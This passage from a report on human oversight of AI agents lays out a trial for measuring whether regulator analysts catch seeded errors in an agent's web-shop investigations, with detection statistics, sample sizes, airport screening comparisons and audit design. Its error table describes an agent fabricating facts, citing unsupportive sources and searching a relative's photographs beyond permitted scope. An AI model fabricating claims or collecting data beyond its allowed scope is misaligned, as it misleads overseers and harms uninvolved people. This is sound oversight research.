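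Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure, dₐ, alongside d′. It includes the ratio *s* between the spread of doubt for harmless items and for dangerous ones:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(D) − s × z(F)]

In a second experiment with 124 screeners, the estimate of *s* was about 0.5. With that value, the three reviewers in the table would score about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8, and the one who is quick to reject would be the most skilled after all. Nobody seems to have measured *s* for analysts who review an agent. Researchers could estimate it in a trial where these analysts rate each claim on a six-point scale from "certainly true" to "certainly false". Each of the five possible cut-offs gives its own pair of detection and false-rejection rates.

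Small samples cause another problem. If an analyst finds all ten errors, her detection rate is 100 per cent and *z* is infinite. Chen and colleagues use a standard correction, which adds half an error to the number found and one to the total. She would then score 10.5 out of 11, or 95 per cent.

### A trial at the regulator

Palmieri and colleagues call for studies of at least 30 people to test whether analysts find fabricated claims, deliberately deceptive content and biased framing in AI-assisted OSINT. The medicines regulator could run a broader version of this test on closed cases involving web shops.

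The agent would investigate each case again while software saved the whole run. Two people who knew the case would then check every claim and correct the agent's mistakes. Otherwise, if an analyst caught one of these mistakes, the study would count it as a false rejection. Finally, the researchers would add known errors of all six kinds.

| Seeded error | How the researchers add it | What counts as finding it |
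|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Add a founding year that no source gives | She removes it or asks for a source |
| Citation that doesn't support its claim | Cite the company register for an e-mail address | She opens the register entry and objects |
| Wrong identity | Substitute a real wrong match from another run | She names the detail that doesn't fit, or leaves the match open |
| Missed source | Use a run in which the agent never opened the Cypriot filings | She opens them or orders the search |
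| Planted source | Add a saved forum post from a fictional rival | She questions how the writer knew |
| Collection outside the permitted scope | Add a search for a fictional relative's photographs | She reports the breach |

An analyst can reject a false claim for a reason unrelated to the error. For example, she might reject the director as the account holder because the contact page looks old-fashioned, without noticing that they are two different men. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded "right-reason hits", rejections that named the requirement the recommendation had broken. The regulator should do the same, using scorers who don't know which group each analyst was in.

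A computer would randomly assign analysts to four groups. The first, the checkpoint group, would see the agent's work at each stop. The researchers would have to prepare a continuation for each likely answer, because an analyst who rejects the English company should then see what the agent finds in Cyprus. The second group would get the finished report with its source trail. The third would get the same report and trail with automatic flags, so any difference between the second and third groups would come from the flags.

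Analysts in the fourth group would investigate the shop without an agent. They would have no agent claims to accept or reject, so the researchers would compare their final reports with those from the other groups. The researchers would also switch on the regulator's fixed limits for half of the agent's runs in each of the other groups. They could then count how many people's accounts the agent opened and how often it still found the right owner.

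The trial needs five main outcomes:

- the detection rate for each kind of error
- the false-rejection rate
- the correction rate, meaning the share of detected errors that the analyst also puts right
- the time per case
- the residual error rate

The correction rate matters because an analyst can doubt a match and still leave the name in the report. A review that takes little time per claim can also take much longer per error found. At one minute per claim, the reviewer would spend nearly 17 hours on 1,000 claims and find 24 errors, or one every 42 minutes.

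Dissanayake and colleagues also distinguish between how attentive people feel, what they do and whether they find the problem. Recording analysts' confidence and the pages they open would help to explain why they miss errors, but neither can replace measuring whether they detect them. The regulator should publish its outcomes and planned analysis before the trial starts, as Palmieri and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can later pick the measure with the best result.

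### How many errors and analysts

To estimate a detection rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the number of errors is:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 93

At a natural error rate of 4 per cent, the researchers would need about 2,325 claims to get 93 false ones. Seeding, or deliberately adding false claims, greatly reduces the number of claims that need to be read.

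The formula treats the 93 errors as independent, which they aren't if each analyst reviews several. A careful analyst will probably catch more of her ten than a careless one. If the correlation between results from the same analyst is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The trial then needs about 177 errors, or 18 analysts with ten errors each. Giving each analyst more errors helps less and less. With this correlation, even a thousand errors from one analyst would count for fewer than ten independent ones. If the correlation were 0.3, the trial would need 35 analysts instead of 18.

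These numbers are for one group. If all 30 analysts in the survey's proposed minimum used the same design and reviewed ten errors each, the margin would be about 8 points, which would make a useful first study. If the researchers divided the 30 among four groups, the margin in each would be about 15 points, and only a very large difference between groups would be clear. The survey doesn't specify how many errors each person should review, so a study with "at least 30" analysts could be fairly precise or very rough.

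Comparing designs takes more people. The table shows how many are needed for an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It assumes ten errors per analyst, the same correlation of 0.1, and a detection rate of 60 per cent in the weaker group.

| Detection rate in the better group | Analysts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15 |
| 75% | 29 |
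| 70% | 68 |

Few regulators have that many analysts, so several offices would probably have to run the trial together. The trial would need fewer analysts if each one tried every design, because each analyst's results could then be compared across designs. But an analyst who has just used automatic flags may keep looking for the kinds of error the flags marked when she tries the next design.

Results for each kind of error will be less precise. Eighteen analysts with ten errors each would together see about 30 of each kind, enough to estimate a 60 per cent detection rate to within about 18 percentage points. Each analyst should also get different errors, because if everyone reviewed the same ten, the trial might mostly measure how hard those ten were to catch.

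### Tests are different from work

Seeding makes errors more common than they are in real cases. In the example, ten errors among 100 claims is two and a half times the natural rate. The luggage searches suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies that compared searches in which 2 per cent of images contained a target with searches in which 50 per cent did.

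The office can correct for part of this. In the trial, 4.5 per cent of the claims the reviewer accepted would be false. If her detection and false-rejection rates stayed the same, the formula gives 1.7 per cent at the natural rate. Predicting how her behaviour would change is harder. *XRIndex*, a paper on a test for choosing baggage screeners, takes the view that rarity affects caution and speed but not d′. If that is right, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 2 per cent of true claims at work, instead of 5, would see her detection rate fall from 60 to 44 per cent. With unequal spreads and an *s* of 0.5, it would fall only to 52 per cent.

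The researchers could instead seed errors in 4 per cent of claims, but each analyst would then have to read 250 claims, or about twelve and a half shop reports, to encounter ten errors. It would be worth doing this with at least some of the analysts, to see how much the rarity of errors affects whether they catch them.

Analysts who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. But accepting a wrong name in a trial has no consequences for anyone, and people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported checking AI output less when the stakes were low, so the two effects could partly cancel out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that few researchers have watched people oversee AI at work. A trial on real closed cases would be more realistic,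 but it still wouldn't reproduce the conditions of a normal week with a full queue.

Identity cases with a known answer are the hardest material to find. The regulator could use cases that ended in a conviction, but those are probably easier than the ones it never solved. In some of them, the court may have relied on the same records as the agent, which makes the known answer less independent. Payment records would be better evidence. The researchers could also recruit owners of small web shops who agree to let analysts try to identify them, as long as the searches don't expose the owners' relatives or customers. Honest volunteers won't hide as well as criminals do, so a good result on their shops would be weak evidence about counterfeiters.

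### Test images at the airport

Airports have tested baggage screeners on the job for years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Many countries require the system, and at many airports EU rules oblige screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

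Screeners at the airport in the study found 88 per cent of the inserted threats. They would probably find a smaller share of real threats, because some of the images were unconvincing. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 per cent unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners found fault with 65 per cent of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those that showed one inside a bag.

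The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the inserted images also do well on a separate certification test. The regulator could likewise use seeded errors to compare two displays, even if the detection rates were too high.

A test of oversight would need realistic errors. A company number with a missing digit would be too easy to spot. Real mistakes from earlier runs would be better, so the trial reuses wrong matches that an agent made.

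Inserting errors into live cases is also riskier for an investigator than for an airport. If the software failed to remove a seeded name before the report went out, the regulator could accuse someone whose name it had picked for a test. It would be safer to prepare whole cases about fictional sellers and mix them with the real ones. Some airports similarly use ready-made images of complete bags, which staff can check beforehand, but they do so only where screeners can't see the actual bag. Analysts can usually see the original sources, so one who looks up a fictional company in the real register will find nothing and realise that the case is a test.

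The office should be slower to judge individuals than an airport is. An analyst who finds 60 per cent of errors in the long run has about a one in six chance of finding four or fewer out of ten. If the regulator retrained everyone who scored that low, it would retrain many people who had just been unlucky.

### Checking the work that went out

A trial result can become outdated, but Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests. They suggest that model updates or new personnel might be reasons to do so. Between trials, the office can audit its ordinary work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who review results over days or weeks and change the system, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. An audit mainly serves the second group, who could, for example, rewrite the agent's instructions if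 the agent kept finding English companies when it should have found Cypriot ones.

The auditor would reinvestigate a random sample of accepted claims without seeing the analyst's reasons. To estimate a residual error rate of 1.7 per cent to within 1 percentage point, she would need about 650 claims. At 200 cases a day with 20 claims each, the office produces that many in about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day. The sample should include extra identity claims because they are rarer and can do more harm.

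The auditor should also check rejected claims. In the 1,000-claim example, a perfect audit would find 16 false claims among those accepted and 24 among those rejected. The office could then work out, without seeding any errors, that its reviewer had caught 24 of the 40 false claims.

Auditors make mistakes too, which can make the reviewer look better or worse than she is. Suppose the reviewer caught 24 errors and missed 16, a detection rate of 60 per cent. If the auditor recognised all 24 caught errors but only 60 per cent of the missed ones, the audit would count about ten missed errors, and the reviewer's detection rate would appear to be 71 per cent. If the auditor also wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the true claims that the reviewer had accepted, the audit would count about 46 true claims as missed errors, and the reviewer's apparent detection rate would fall to about 30 per cent.

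A second person with the same evidence is therefore a poor standard for judging the reviewer. The auditor needs more time and, where the law allows, records that the reviewer didn't have, such as the shop's payment details. Two auditors working separately could use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed, though they too may overlook the same things.

Even a good audit of accepted claims can't find sources that the agent never opened. To find them, the auditor has to redo the search from the beginning for a few cases.

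### Results that would favour each view

The argument for checkpoints gets much stronger if the checkpoint group catches more wrong identities than the analysts who see only the finished report and its trail. Checkpoints improve accuracy only if errors are easier to spot along the way, and this result would be direct evidence that they are. The group would also have to keep catching errors from the first case to the last, preferably over several weeks, because people take time to start approving by habit. Even if the groups caught the same share of errors, the regulator might keep the checkpoint before a search of someone's accounts, since later review can't undo the search.

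Source trails and automatic checks would be better than checkpoints if the groups using them left no more errors than the checkpoint group and took clearly less time. Showing that they left no more errors would require a large trial, because with 18 analysts in each group, the researchers could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. They should also look separately at errors that the software didn't flag. If analysts with flags catch fewer of these than analysts with the trail alone, the flags are making unmarked claims look safe, and the office would have to weigh the errors missed against those the flags help it find.

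The case for fixed limits would be strongest if every group of reviewers missed most of the wrong identities and planted sources, especially when errors were rare. Each limit would still have to be judged by its own effects. Poor review would not justify a cap on personal data that stopped the agent from finding the right owner and prevented few misidentifications. A cap that kept the agent away from hundreds of uninvolved people and prevented only a few correct identifications would be worth having even with good reviewers.

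If the analysts without an agent wrongly named fewer people than those with one, in about the same time, the regulator would have a good reason to leave identification to humans and use the agent only to collect records.
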